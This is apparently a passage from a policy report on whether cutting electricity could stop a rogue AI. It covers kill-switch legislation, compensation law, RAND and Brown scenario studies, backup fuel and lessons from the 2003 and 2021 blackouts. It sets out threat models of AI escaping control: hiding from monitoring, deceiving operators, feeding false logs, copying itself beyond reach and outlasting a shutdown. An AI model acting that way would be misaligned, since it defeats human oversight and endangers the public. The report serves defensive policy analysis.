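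The clause would only allow ministers to make regulations creating the power, so they would need a second round of lawmaking after the bill passed before they could order a shutdown. The offence covers breaches of the duties to prepare, and the regulations would have to make clear that disobeying a shutdown order was also a crime. If a minister reasonably believed that an operator was committing an offence or about to commit one, the regulations could let the minister close the premises, turn off the systems or take "any other action necessary" to control the risk. That might include having the local network company cut the supply to the site, but it would be a poor legal basis for cutting power to the surrounding area.

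### What happened to the British clause

Eleven other MPs, including Labour and Conservative members, sponsored new clause 12. The campaign group ControlAI says on its website, in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that it worked with Sobel on the proposal. Sobel argued that coordinated cyberattacks threaten critical infrastructure and that a superintelligent AI beyond human control could do as much harm as a nuclear strike. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that Britain lacks real sovereignty over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on a threat within its borders, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

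The government did not endorse new clause 12, and MPs never voted on it. It was one of many proposals before the House of Commons on June 16, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that MPs voted on three of the others, rejected all three and then passed the bill.

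Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, and Baroness Kidron revived the idea in the House of Lords. Their version, in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), also covers companies that deploy AI on a large scale and adds prison terms of up to two years. Clement-Jones called the power a "vital safety net", ITPro reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

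By early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. On October 19 the government put forward its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine it. By both accounts, the amendment is mainly about inspection and prevention. The bill was still before Parliament on November 28, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification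 rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Ministers may not need the clause to shut down a data center. The bill already lets them give directions to regulated organizations in some cases when national security is at risk, and it brings large data centers under regulation. A minister could argue that these directions can include an order to shut down. The government told MPs that it would normally lay copies of the directions before Parliament, with exceptions for national security, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

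### Compensation for a wrongful cut

If officials in the United States blacked out a city for three days to stop an AI, then discovered that the AI had never been there, most people who suffered losses would struggle to recover them.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use, but the Supreme Court has interpreted this narrowly in emergencies. In 1942 the government ordered gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent war work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Court refused the owners compensation, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), by contrast, the government had seized a coal mine to avert a strike, and the Court made it cover the operating losses. A business that loses power seems closer to the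 gold mines, because the government would not have taken possession of it.

Families of people who died would also have difficulty suing the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows lawsuits for negligence but excludes decisions that involve policy judgment, and a decision to black out a city would almost certainly count as one.

Utilities also have considerable protection from lawsuits. A jury found that Consolidated Edison's gross negligence contributed to New York's 1977 blackout. But in *Strauss v. Belle Realty Co.* (1985), the state's highest court rejected a claim against the company from a 77-year-old tenant who fell on a dark staircase, because the landlord, not the tenant, was the utility's customer for the lighting there. In 2023, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that ERCOT has sovereign immunity, the government's protection from lawsuits, which blocked claims over the 2021 power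 cuts.

The emergency statutes provide for some payments, mostly within the industry. Section 202(c) lets federal officials decide what the companies affected by an order owe one another, and section 215A lets companies recover the substantial costs of obeying an order. Neither section compensates customers for their losses in a blackout, such as spoiled food.

New clause 12 is more generous. It would let the High Court order compensation when ministers had used their enforcement powers, for example by turning off the systems themselves, but it has no equivalent for an operator that simply obeyed a shutdown order. An operator might therefore do better financially by waiting for officials to arrive, which is a bad incentive in an emergency. Only the operator or provider could apply to the court, so other businesses that rent space in the building would have no claim under the clause.

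### Acting first and settling the law later

One objection is that the law would hardly matter in a real emergency, because officials would give the order, operators would obey, and the courts would decide afterwards whether it was legal.

Two past cases give this reply some support. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, although no statute allowed it. The seizure had lasted 55 days when the Supreme Court ruled against it in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In 1942, British forces destroyed oil installations in Burma to keep them from the Japanese army. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1964 that the owners were entitled to compensation, but Parliament retroactively cancelled that right the next year.

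Officials can also stretch existing laws quickly. In June 2026, according to Roll Call, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models. Colgan and colleagues conclude that no US authority could lawfully act fast enough against a rogue agent, but this case suggests that an agency in a hurry may find a statute nobody expected it to use.

The comparison is weaker for a regional power cut. The Commerce Department was dealing with one company that knew its own systems and could comply by changing who had access. A power cut depends on staff at a grid operator and several utilities, who would have to break their own reliability rules because of a phone call. They would want a written order and someone else to accept liability. Sections 202(c) and 215A protect companies that obey orders under those sections, but might not protect them if an order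 went beyond what the law allows. Some companies would obey anyway, while others would consult their lawyers first. If only half the utilities took part, the cut might do most of the harm without stopping the AI.

Shutdown equipment has to be in place before an emergency, and without a law already in force, nobody can make a data center install a remote shutdown switch, include its generators in the shutdown plan or rehearse a shutdown. Lieu said "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" in making this argument for the AI Kill Switch Act.

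The legal risk would also grow with time. A judge is unlikely to intervene in the first few hours, when the facts are unclear and the government is warning of catastrophe. By the second week, hospitals and businesses would be suing to get the power back, and the government would need evidence that the threat remained. If a court ordered the power back on before responders had finished the verification that Gruetzemacher recommends, the region would have gone through the blackout without anyone being sure that it had worked.

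## Scenario studies of cutting power to stop an AI system

Even with a lawful order and willing utilities, the machines might keep running. Few people have studied this problem. The fullest treatments are the Brown University white paper by Colgan and colleagues and two publications from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Michael Vermeer wrote one of the RAND papers and co-wrote the other, and Gruetzemacher reviewed one of them before publication. All three works rely on invented scenarios, and none includes a trial on real equipment.

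### Six responses, with the grid last

Colgan and colleagues rank the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six levels. Grid disconnection comes last because it is the least precise and most costly.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect the problem through monitoring | The developer, or the firm using the AI | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
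| 2 | Disconnect the AI from the network and cancel its accounts | The developer or cloud company | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
| 4 | Shut down the data center | The data center's operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems |
| 5 | Force other companies to cut the network connections | Internet carriers, exchange points and owners of shared data centers | Officials must reach many companies, and a single missed connection is a problem |
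| 6 | Cut the grid supply | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

Companies are already working on the lower rungs. OpenAI overhauled its response system after AI agents escaped their intended controls and together compromised the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. OpenAI now aims for fully automatic shutdowns in severe cases, Axios reported. If such measures work, the sixth rung will not be needed.

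Colgan and colleagues list four ways the earlier responses could fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons, or it may be unable to. The AI may have turned the developer's own accounts and monitoring against it. The people in charge may not agree in time that the AI is out of control. If each failure had a one-in-ten chance and they were independent, all four would happen together in only one case in 10,000. But Colgan and colleagues warn that they aren't independent, because a capable AI could cause all four by deceiving or pressuring the people involved.

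That warning also applies to the sixth rung. An AI that can mislead a data center operator might also mislead a utility, or compromise the computers that carry the shutdown order. A switch that a crew opens by hand is harder to interfere with, but the AI might still interfere with the order to send the crew.

### A dangerous system at a known address

In the white paper, Colgan and colleagues focus mainly on moderately dangerous systems that run on identifiable hardware and that no developer can shut down. Their example is the agent that extorts hospitals from a shared data center. The first few rungs would probably be enough to stop a weaker system, while a stronger one might move elsewhere before anyone issued an order. Their case for cutting power doesn't depend on a threat to civilisation, and in an emergency that severe, officials might simply ignore the legal and organisational obstacles.

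The likelihood of such a middle case depends on how AI develops. A forum post, *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI*, argues that AI abilities may keep growing unevenly, so a dangerous system could still have weaknesses people can exploit. It cites the fact that AI agents lag behind humans at long-term planning, but this evidence is getting weaker as agents take on longer tasks.

The middle-range scenario supports disconnecting a facility much better than disconnecting a region, because officials know the facility's address. They could also send police with a court order to shut down the servers and generators, so the main advantage of cutting grid power would be speed. Colgan and colleagues think the realistic option is to go through the courts if private firms won't act, and they call grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop".

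Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail today, including difficulty finding the hardware, backup power at the site, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) warns that a court order might come too late to stop the agent from copying itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues also complain that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision. That criticism fits the American kill switch bill better than the British clause, which would require drills and shutdown equipment.

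They cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. The Northern Virginia disturbances of July 2024 and July 2026 both fit that description. The first involved 60 data centers, according to Quartz (2026). In the second, the switch to backup power took about 30 seconds, according to ZURB's *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*.

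### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND ran its exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025, and published the results that October. Each session lasted two hours and required no preparation. The participants played the president's senior national security officials. In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents, which had spread worldwide and begun taking over factories.

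In all four sessions, participants wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but questioned whether the government could do it on a wide scale. They also asked for a list of vulnerable infrastructure to "unplug", by which they meant taking systems such as water offline before an attacker could reach them, rather than cutting off an AI's electricity. They asked how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and wanted plans that would avoid catastrophic effects on residents. No such plan existed, and participants thought the United States had not done the thinking or built the capabilities to produce one.

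They came closest to endorsing a power cut when they proposed isolating data centers that might be compromised, which they considered worth doing whoever had launched the attack. Their ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from isolating a single infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area.

Two of their concerns would also complicate a regional cut. Participants in one session said the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and internet system, so officials might have no trustworthy way to send orders to grid operators. In every session, some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would require AI. A blackout could shut down the defenders' computers along with the attacker's.

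The sessions are better evidence of what decision-makers would want to know than of what would work. RAND's figures add up to 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former officials, 11 of them in the same session, and the rest were analysts. In the scenario, the AI spread around the world before anyone identified it, so participants could not try cutting power early at a few sites.

### RAND's paper on global countermeasures

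A month later, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) assessed three responses to an AI that had already spread across the world. These were exploding nuclear weapons in space to create pulses that damage electronics on the ground, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power.

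Vermeer selected options that might have global reach and that the United States could conceivably carry out alone at short notice. The paper leaves out cutting power to data centers because it is a local measure, but Vermeer says the excluded measures are likely to be critical elements of an overall strategy.

None of the three global options looked reliable. Covering the mainland United States with a strong electromagnetic pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 nuclear detonations, buildings would shield many of the computers inside them, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. The internet has too many alternative routes for anyone to shut it down completely, and a partial shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. Programs designed to hunt the AI are speculative and might themselves escape control.

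A blackout looks almost moderate compared with these. Vermeer remarks in a single sentence that where responders can identify specific targets, they might cut power to a cluster of data centers or to a region instead of using a pulse. The paper does not work out how long the cut would need to last or whom it would harm.

Under the paper's test, a pulse attack makes sense only if it damages the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than people's ability to respond. Cutting power to a region would have to pass the same test, and would probably fail it for the first hours or days because, unlike homes, most data centers have generators.

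### Backup fuel and the length of a cut

How long a typical data center can run after a power cut depends mainly on how much diesel it has. The Uptime Institute, whose standards the industry widely uses, requires at least 12 hours of fuel on site. Gottlieb, citing the state's environment agency, reports in *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* that data centers in Loudoun County, Virginia, ran on backup power for several days in the summer of 2025 after a fire knocked out the substation that served them. Trucks could have brought more fuel during that time, so their tanks did not necessarily hold several days' worth.

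To stop every machine in a region, officials would have to keep the power off until the best-supplied site ran out, and then for as long as it took to check that the threat was gone:

minimum length of cut = longest backup time at any target site + time to verify

Suppose verification takes one day.

| Longest backup time | Minimum length of cut | Share of the cut that passes before the last machine stops |
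|---|---|---|
| None | 1 day | 0 percent |
| 12 hours | 1.5 days | 33 percent |
| 2 days | 3 days | 67 percent |
| 4 days | 5 days | 80 percent |

With four days of backup, at least one of the targets is still computing for 80 percent of the blackout that residents go through. The blackout has to last until every site runs out of backup power. If eleven sites run out after two days and the twelfth after a week, the whole region goes without power for the full week. Officials who don't know where all the machines are also won't know how much fuel those sites have.

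A site can also make its fuel last longer by turning off equipment. If it turns off three-quarters of its equipment, two days of fuel would last about eight days, or somewhat less because generators are less efficient at low output. Whoever controls the site, whether a person or an AI, would presumably keep the most important work running.

Fuel deliveries could keep a data center running indefinitely, but officials could stop them more easily at a large site than at a small one. A large diesel generator burns roughly 70 gallons for each megawatt-hour it produces, so a 100-megawatt data center would need 7,000 gallons an hour, nearly a full tanker truck. Officials would easily notice a line of trucks at the gate and could block it with a few police cars. A one-megawatt site uses only about 1,700 gallons a day, so one truck could keep it running for more than four days.

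The main reason to consider a regional cut is to reach small sites at unknown addresses, but those are also the sites where officials would find it hardest to stop fuel deliveries. Officials would have to control fuel across the whole region, including the diesel that hospitals, waterworks and telephone companies need for their generators. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, expects them to plan for 96 hours without outside help but does not require them to store that much fuel. A complete ban on deliveries could therefore shut down hospitals before it shut down the best-supplied data centers.

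Rationing would be less dangerous. Officials could approve fuel deliveries only to listed customers, such as hospitals. They would have to enforce the list during a blackout, with poor communications, and draw it up then too if nobody had prepared it in advance. If a hospital kept its patient records in a shared data center, officials would also have to choose between supplying fuel to a suspect building and cutting doctors off from the records.

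Some backup systems would fail early. The power demand of AI computing swings sharply, and OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) lists batteries, generators and cooling units among the equipment that has malfunctioned or worn out too soon. Malik (2026) covers the same problem in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. A few breakdowns would make those sites shut down sooner, but the regional cut would have to last just as long unless the longest-lasting site was among them.

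Emergency orders like the Energy Department's in July 2026 also give operators practice at running without the grid.

### AI sites with their own power plants

A growing number of AI sites have generation meant to run all the time. Vincent (2026), in *Power First*, describes on-site plants changing from a backup into permanent infrastructure. The risk analysis firm Occam Edge counted 12 projects that use on-site power as their main supply, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). The 12 projects have a combined announced capacity of about 10,600 megawatts, more than twice the demand of the region in the earlier worked example.

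Colossus, built in Memphis by Elon Musk's company xAI, is an example of a very large AI data center. Musk has written that it and two nearby xAI data centers will need nearly 2,000 megawatts when fully running, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that dozens of temporary gas turbines are powering the expansion.

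Cutting grid power doesn't directly affect a site that runs on its own gas turbines instead of the grid. The turbines usually get their fuel from a pipeline, so they don't depend on fuel stored on site. A blackout might eventually stop them by cutting power to the pipeline's electric compressors, but that would also deprive other power plants and heating customers of gas. It would be far better to close the valve on the branch line that serves the site. Stopping a gas-powered site would therefore be mainly up to the gas company, which the proposals for an electrical cut leave out.

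Announced capacity can be delayed or go offline, however. Axios reports that New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline for the planned fuel cells at Project Jupiter, a 2,500-megawatt campus for Oracle and OpenAI, which could delay the project for years. At a much smaller off-grid data center in Virginia, the gas turbines were offline for 24 hours and the site ran on diesel. Officials who cut off the gas there would still have had to shut down the diesel generators.

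Other developers have chosen not to install backup power. A computing hall in Atlanta, built for an estimated 304,279 chips, has neither backup generators nor batteries (Rojas, 2026, *An Atlanta computing hall built for an estimated 304,279 chips skipped backup*). It relies on a local grid that engineers rate as available 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of outage a year. If the utility disconnected the hall, the machines would stop at once.

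Size is therefore a poor guide to how well a power cut would work. Officials would need an advance record of how each large site gets its electricity and how long it can run without the grid.

### What a cut could achieve

The Atlanta hall is the clearest case in favour of cutting power. When officials know a site's address and it has little or no backup, disconnecting it is fast and leaves the neighbours' power on. If a site has generators, a grid cut still limits how long it can run, provided that police can keep fuel trucks away.

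A power cut might also help without stopping the AI completely. An AI that loses a third of its machines has less computing power, although it could drop its least useful work first. In the white paper's scenario, the agent adapts faster than the defenders can respond, so slowing it down could give them time to cancel accounts and repair systems. This is a good reason to cut power to selected data centers, but a much weaker reason to black out the city where the defenders work, because they need electricity too.

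*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector*, a forum post, describes control over electricity as one of several layers of defense. According to the post, this layer would matter most where dangerous AI depends on large, visible sites that need permits, and less where computing is scattered or off the grid. Energy regulation could also require data centers to disclose more about themselves, which would help find the machines even if nobody ever cut the power.

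An operator who knows that the utility can disconnect the building also has less reason to stall when officials ask for a voluntary shutdown. This works because a threat to disconnect a single site is believable. A government's threat to black out a million people to pressure one operator would be much less believable.

Officials might hesitate to cut power even to a single building. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* doubts that people would press an emergency button if they had one. Its example is the OpenAI board, which fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and saw him return within days. That dispute was about one executive, so the comparison is loose, but it shows how quickly a decision can be reversed when employees, investors and customers all oppose it. A regional blackout would have far more opponents, and most of them could not check the evidence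 for it.

Preparing for a shutdown carries its own risk. The Washington Examiner opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a switch built into AI systems would itself be dangerous. A central control that could black out a region would raise a similar concern, since an attacker who captured it could cause a blackout even when there was no AI emergency. Written plans and manual switches carry less of that risk than a new remote control system.

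### Copies elsewhere, other countries and restarts

The most serious weakness of a regional power cut is that the AI may already have left the region, or may spread while its machines run on backup power. Network equipment often has backup power too, so connections could keep working for days on generator fuel. Responders would need to cut the network links before the electricity or at the same time, and the power cut would achieve little unless they succeeded.

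If officials think there is a 30 percent chance that every copy of the AI is still inside the region, and a 50 percent chance that a power cut would stop all of them if so, the overall chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent. Ignoring any benefit from slowing the AI, the cut is then worthwhile only if the harm that success would prevent is at least about seven times the harm of the blackout. Better information about where the AI is would raise the chance of success, but it would also make it easier to cut off individual sites and leave the power on in the rest of the region.

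Some forum writers doubt that faster shutdowns would help much. *Can't we just unplug it?* says such shutdowns may be "a minor palliative", because an AI's abilities could grow so quickly that people recognise the danger too late. This argument depends on very rapid progress, so it applies less to the agent in the white paper, which takes several weeks to break into a few hundred organisations.

American officials also can't order a foreign utility to cut power, and the white paper covers only legal powers inside the United States. RAND's participants concluded in all four sessions that they would need international cooperation, including with China, and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before any crisis. Without that cooperation, a country could black out its own cities while the same AI kept running abroad.

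Finally, a copy that responders have missed could resume when the power returns, so Gruetzemacher wants verification before power is restored. An AI model's files stay on the disk without electricity, and many servers restart automatically. If twelve sites each hold a copy, and inspectors have a 95 percent chance of finding the one at each site, their chance of finding all twelve is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or about 54 percent.

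Hospitals would need their power back before the inspectors had finished. Restoring a hospital's feeder line would also restart any servers on that line, unless a crew first disconnected the other buildings one by one.

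## Investigations of the 2003 Northeast blackout and the 2021 Texas power cuts

On August 14, 2003, an uncontrolled failure blacked out much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. On February 15, 2021, the Texas grid operator deliberately cut power to millions of people to avoid a similar collapse. Disconnecting a region to stop AI would leave the whole area without power, as in 2003, but someone would have ordered it, as in Texas.

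Official investigators reconstructed both events from control-room records and automatic recordings of frequency and power flow. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force modelled the 2003 collapse in steps of 1/240 of a second. The main account of the Texas power cuts is FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021).

Investigations like these are good at establishing what failed, in what order and usually why, but they are a little less dependable on how long people went without power. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003) said that some parts of the United States had no power for two days, and the final report changed this to four. Neither team set out to measure deaths or costs. They took those figures from other sources, such as a news organisation's count of at least 210 deaths in Texas and an industry group's estimate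 that the 2003 blackout cost the United States $4 billion to $10 billion.

### How the 2003 blackout spread

The trouble began around Cleveland and Akron in northern Ohio. At 1:31 p.m. a 597-megawatt generating unit on Lake Erie shut down, and the local utility, FirstEnergy, had to import more power over long-distance lines. By 3 p.m. it was importing about a fifth of the power its customers used.

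FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m., and two of its servers then failed. Its computer support staff knew about the server failures, but for more than an hour the control-room operators did not realise that their screens were out of date. When other companies phoned with warnings, the operators checked the old data and discounted them. MISO, which oversaw the area's reliability, was also without its early-warning model for most of the afternoon, because an analyst had fixed a data error and gone to lunch without switching the automatic updates back on.

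Beginning at 3:05 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's 345,000-volt lines touched trees and failed within an hour. Their power shifted to smaller lines, which began to fail too. At 4:05:57 another large line, Sammis-Star, disconnected without touching anything. Its relay was set to disconnect the line when voltage divided by current fell very low, as it does in a short circuit. The overloaded line was carrying so much current at such a low voltage that it produced the same result.

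For the next three minutes, the grid settled after each new failure. Then lines across Ohio and Michigan began to disconnect within seconds of one another. At 4:10:38 Cleveland lost its last large link to Pennsylvania, so Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit could draw power only the long way round Lake Erie, through New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped to 3,700 megawatts. About a second later, 2,100 megawatts was flowing the other way. Relays along the route responded to the surges as if they were faults and disconnected more lines.

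By 4:10:45, New York, New England, eastern Michigan and most of Ontario had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. This area had been importing power and now had too little of its own. It split into isolated sections, most of which lost power. At least 265 power plants had shut down by 4:13, seven minutes after Sammis-Star failed. The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand.

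The last few minutes of the 2003 blackout unfolded too fast for anyone to stop, but FirstEnergy had most of the afternoon to act before then. The Task Force concluded that the whole blackout might have been prevented by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed. That is about one-fortieth of the demand eventually lost. The Task Force also recommended shielding operators from liability or retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines. An operator who blacked out a region to stop an AI would have no approved guidelines to follow, so this protection might not apply.

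Operators cutting power to a region would need their screens to see which switches had opened and whether the neighbouring grid was stable. An ordinary software failure left FirstEnergy's operators without working alarms for an hour, and they did not notice. The agent in the opening scenario, which breaks into utilities and feeds its owner false logs, might cause such a failure deliberately.

### Areas that kept power in 2003

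Most of New England and Canada's Maritime Provinces kept power, although they had lost their connections to the rest of the eastern grid. They had enough power plants running to supply nearly everyone, and automatic relays in New England disconnected about 1,100 megawatts of demand to cover the shortfall. Local plants, two large hydroelectric stations in Ontario and a line from Québec kept supplying about half of western New York's demand. Northwestern Ontario separated from the rest of the province's grid but remained connected to Manitoba and Minnesota.

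Most of PJM's customers south and west of the break noticed little. The Task Force gives several reasons. The surges weakened with distance, and dense networks of very high-voltage lines absorbed them better than the sparse network in Michigan did. Some long lines between Pennsylvania and New York disconnected early, which kept the disturbance from spreading further. Operators in PJM, New York and New England had also prepared extra voltage support for a hot afternoon.

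Automatic load shedding disconnected 10,648 megawatts of demand in New York and 7,800 in Ontario, but large parts of both still lost power. Power kept swinging back and forth across the area, so supply and demand never stayed matched for long. Many generators had also disconnected themselves before load shedding could restore the balance, some in conditions that posed no real danger to the equipment. The investigators could not fully explain why so many shut down so early, because the owners of 40 percent of the units gave no useful information about the cause.

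New England's survival means that opening the transmission lines around a region would not necessarily black it out. If the region had enough generation of its own, its homes and data centers could keep their power. Officials would also have to shut down the power plants inside the boundary or disconnect customers feeder by feeder. They could not rely on an imbalance between supply and demand to cause a complete blackout, because some pockets might keep their power, as western New York's did, and nobody could be sure in advance where.

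### How service returned in 2003

Automatic switches restored power to most of Toledo soon after it went out. Consolidated Edison reconnected its last New York City customers after about 29 hours, while some other parts of the United States had no power for four days. One benefit of the protective equipment shutting generators down early was that most were undamaged and could help rebuild the grid. Operators could also use power from the areas that had kept it to restore service outward from there.

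Ontario's shortage lasted longer. Parts of the province had rolling outages for more than a week after the blackout because there was not enough electricity for all the reconnected customers. Nuclear reactors were a large part of the problem. After a reactor of the type Ontario uses shuts down completely, xenon builds up in its fuel and absorbs the neutrons that sustain the reaction, so operators generally have to wait a day or more before restarting it. A reactor that disconnects from the grid but keeps running at reduced power can return within hours. To keep it running, operators must handle its adjuster rods correctly, and the Task Force asked Ontario's nuclear companies to review their procedures and training for doing this.

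A planned disconnection would give nuclear operators some warning. But if the region contained several reactors and they shut down completely, residents could face rolling outages after officials declared the emergency over.

### The Texas grid on the night of February 15, 2021

Cold weather had been disabling power plants in Texas for a week before the grid nearly failed. On the evening of February 14, demand reached a winter record of 69,871 megawatts. Plants began to fail faster at about 10 p.m., and the grid lost roughly another 6,000 megawatts of supply in three hours. For more than two days starting the next morning, an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was unavailable, nearly half the record demand.

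FERC and NERC examined 4,124 generator failures and reductions in output across Texas and neighbouring states. They attributed 44 percent to frozen equipment, such as wind turbine blades or the water-filled tubes that plants use to measure pressure. Another 31 percent came from fuel problems, mainly a lack of natural gas. About four-fifths of the freezing failures happened at temperatures within the limits in the plants' own specifications.

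ERCOT called on customers who had contracts to reduce their use, but plants kept failing. At 1:20 a.m. it ordered the first involuntary cut.

| Time on February 15 | Frequency, in hertz | Total cut ordered so far, in megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 1:20 a.m. | 59.944 | 1,000 |
| 1:45 a.m. | 59.820 | 2,000 |
| 1:50 a.m. | 59.496 | 5,000 |
| 1:55 a.m. | 59.306 | 8,500 |
| 2:02 a.m. | Above 60 | 10,500 |

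The first cut brought the frequency back to 60 hertz within six minutes, but more plants then failed. The plants still running had almost no spare output, so even small losses noticeably lowered the frequency. When a 133-megawatt unit shut down at 1:18 a.m., the frequency fell by about 0.03 hertz.

At 1:51 a.m. the Texas grid's frequency dropped below 59.4 hertz. This started a nine-minute timer in the protective relays of power plants that were producing about 17,000 megawatts, more than a quarter of the supply. If the timer had run out, those plants would have disconnected, and the whole grid might have gone dark. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds.

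The Texas grid could have failed sooner than the usual account of its near-total blackout suggests. The frequency fell to 59.304 hertz, almost exactly the level at which automatic relays begin to disconnect customers, and relays covering 276 megawatts did operate. If another large plant had failed at that moment, the relays would probably have cut 5 percent of demand at once. FERC and NERC say this might have saved the grid, or it might have pushed voltage or frequency too high and disconnected more plants. It would take a detailed simulation to determine which.

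The cuts took some minutes to reduce demand. ERCOT ordered another 3,000 megawatts of cuts at 1:50 a.m., but demand was no lower four minutes later. By 2:15 a.m., demand had fallen by 10,745 megawatts. In under an hour, Texas utilities had disconnected about twice the demand of the 5,000-megawatt region in the earlier example. This is the best evidence that existing switches could black out a region quickly.

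The speed of the Texas cuts does not show that a whole region could safely be cut off as quickly. Those cuts reduced demand to match a shortage of supply, whereas cutting off a region could leave a surplus. Even so, the Texas cuts went slightly too far. The frequency rose to 60.094 hertz, above the normal 60, and by 2:30 a.m. ERCOT had told utilities to reconnect 1,500 megawatts.

More plants failed during the day, and by about 7 p.m. ERCOT had ordered cuts of 20,000 megawatts. It ordered the last customers reconnected at 11:55 p.m. on February 17, almost 71 hours after the first cut. Some people went without power for up to four days, partly because ice had damaged local lines and crews had to reconnect some customers by hand.

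FERC and NERC report that more than 4.5 million people lost power in Texas in 2021. The true number may be more than twice as high, because news outlets at the time gave a similar figure for homes and businesses, and many homes have several occupants.

### Why the Texas cuts did not rotate

ERCOT intended the cuts to rotate between neighbourhoods, but many households went without power for hours or days. The earlier formula, megawatts to be shed divided by megawatts in the pool, helps to explain why.

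Suppose demand without any cuts would have been 70,000 megawatts. Texas utilities had to keep a quarter of it, 17,500 megawatts, on feeders with automatic relays, which left 52,500 megawatts available for rotating cuts. Even if none of the remaining feeders had served a hospital or waterworks, a cut of 20,000 megawatts would have left each group of feeders without power 38 percent of the time. If feeders serving such critical sites had carried another 20,000 megawatts, only 32,500 would have been available, and each group would have been without power 62 percent of the time.

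These are averages, and some utilities had even less room. Austin Energy's general manager said there was "no more energy we can shut off" to bring other customers back, because every feeder still on served critical sites. ERCOT told utilities several times to use feeders from the second stage of the automatic scheme, which weakened the grid's protection against another sudden failure. FERC and NERC would have preferred utilities to start with the last stage, which the grid was least likely to need.

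Some of the hardship may have been avoidable. One utility found that feeders with automatic relays carried more than 60 percent of its remaining demand, because it had cut so many others. The rule required only 25 percent. With better monitoring, the utility might have been able to cut some of these feeders in turn and restore power to other households for a while. But utilities' plans assumed much smaller and shorter cuts, and nobody had prepared for one that lasted three days.

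FERC and NERC recommended more remote-controlled switches along each feeder, so that operators could turn off one branch while keeping the power on for a hospital on another. They also suggested using smart meters to help find and disconnect large customers that aren't critical, such as an idle factory. This equipment would also make facility disconnection easier, because a utility that can switch off one branch or one meter has less need to black out a neighbourhood to reach a few servers in an office building.

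### Gas wells and processing plants that lost power

The power cuts also reduced the fuel supply to power plants, which made the shortage worse. Texas generates much of its electricity from natural gas, and gas companies use electricity to run wells and the plants that remove liquids from the gas. Most of the production and processing sites that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on utilities' lists of critical customers, so utilities sometimes disconnected them.

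Gas companies lost power partly because the state form they could use to request protection excluded "field services", a category that usually included producers. At least one producer had signed up to be paid for turning off its equipment in an emergency. ERCOT did not realise that its orders would cut power to the gas industry, because local utilities chose which feeders to switch off.

FERC and NERC found that the weather reduced gas production more than loss of power did. They attribute 58 percent of the fall to the weather, including frozen wells and icy roads that kept crews away. They attribute 23.5 percent to loss of power in one passage of their report and 21.5 percent in another. Ice bringing down power lines caused some of that loss of power, and the investigators could not tell how much came from the deliberate cuts. The timing also suggests that the cuts worsened an existing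 gas shortage. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60 percent had already failed or reduced their output by February 14, before ERCOT cut anyone off.

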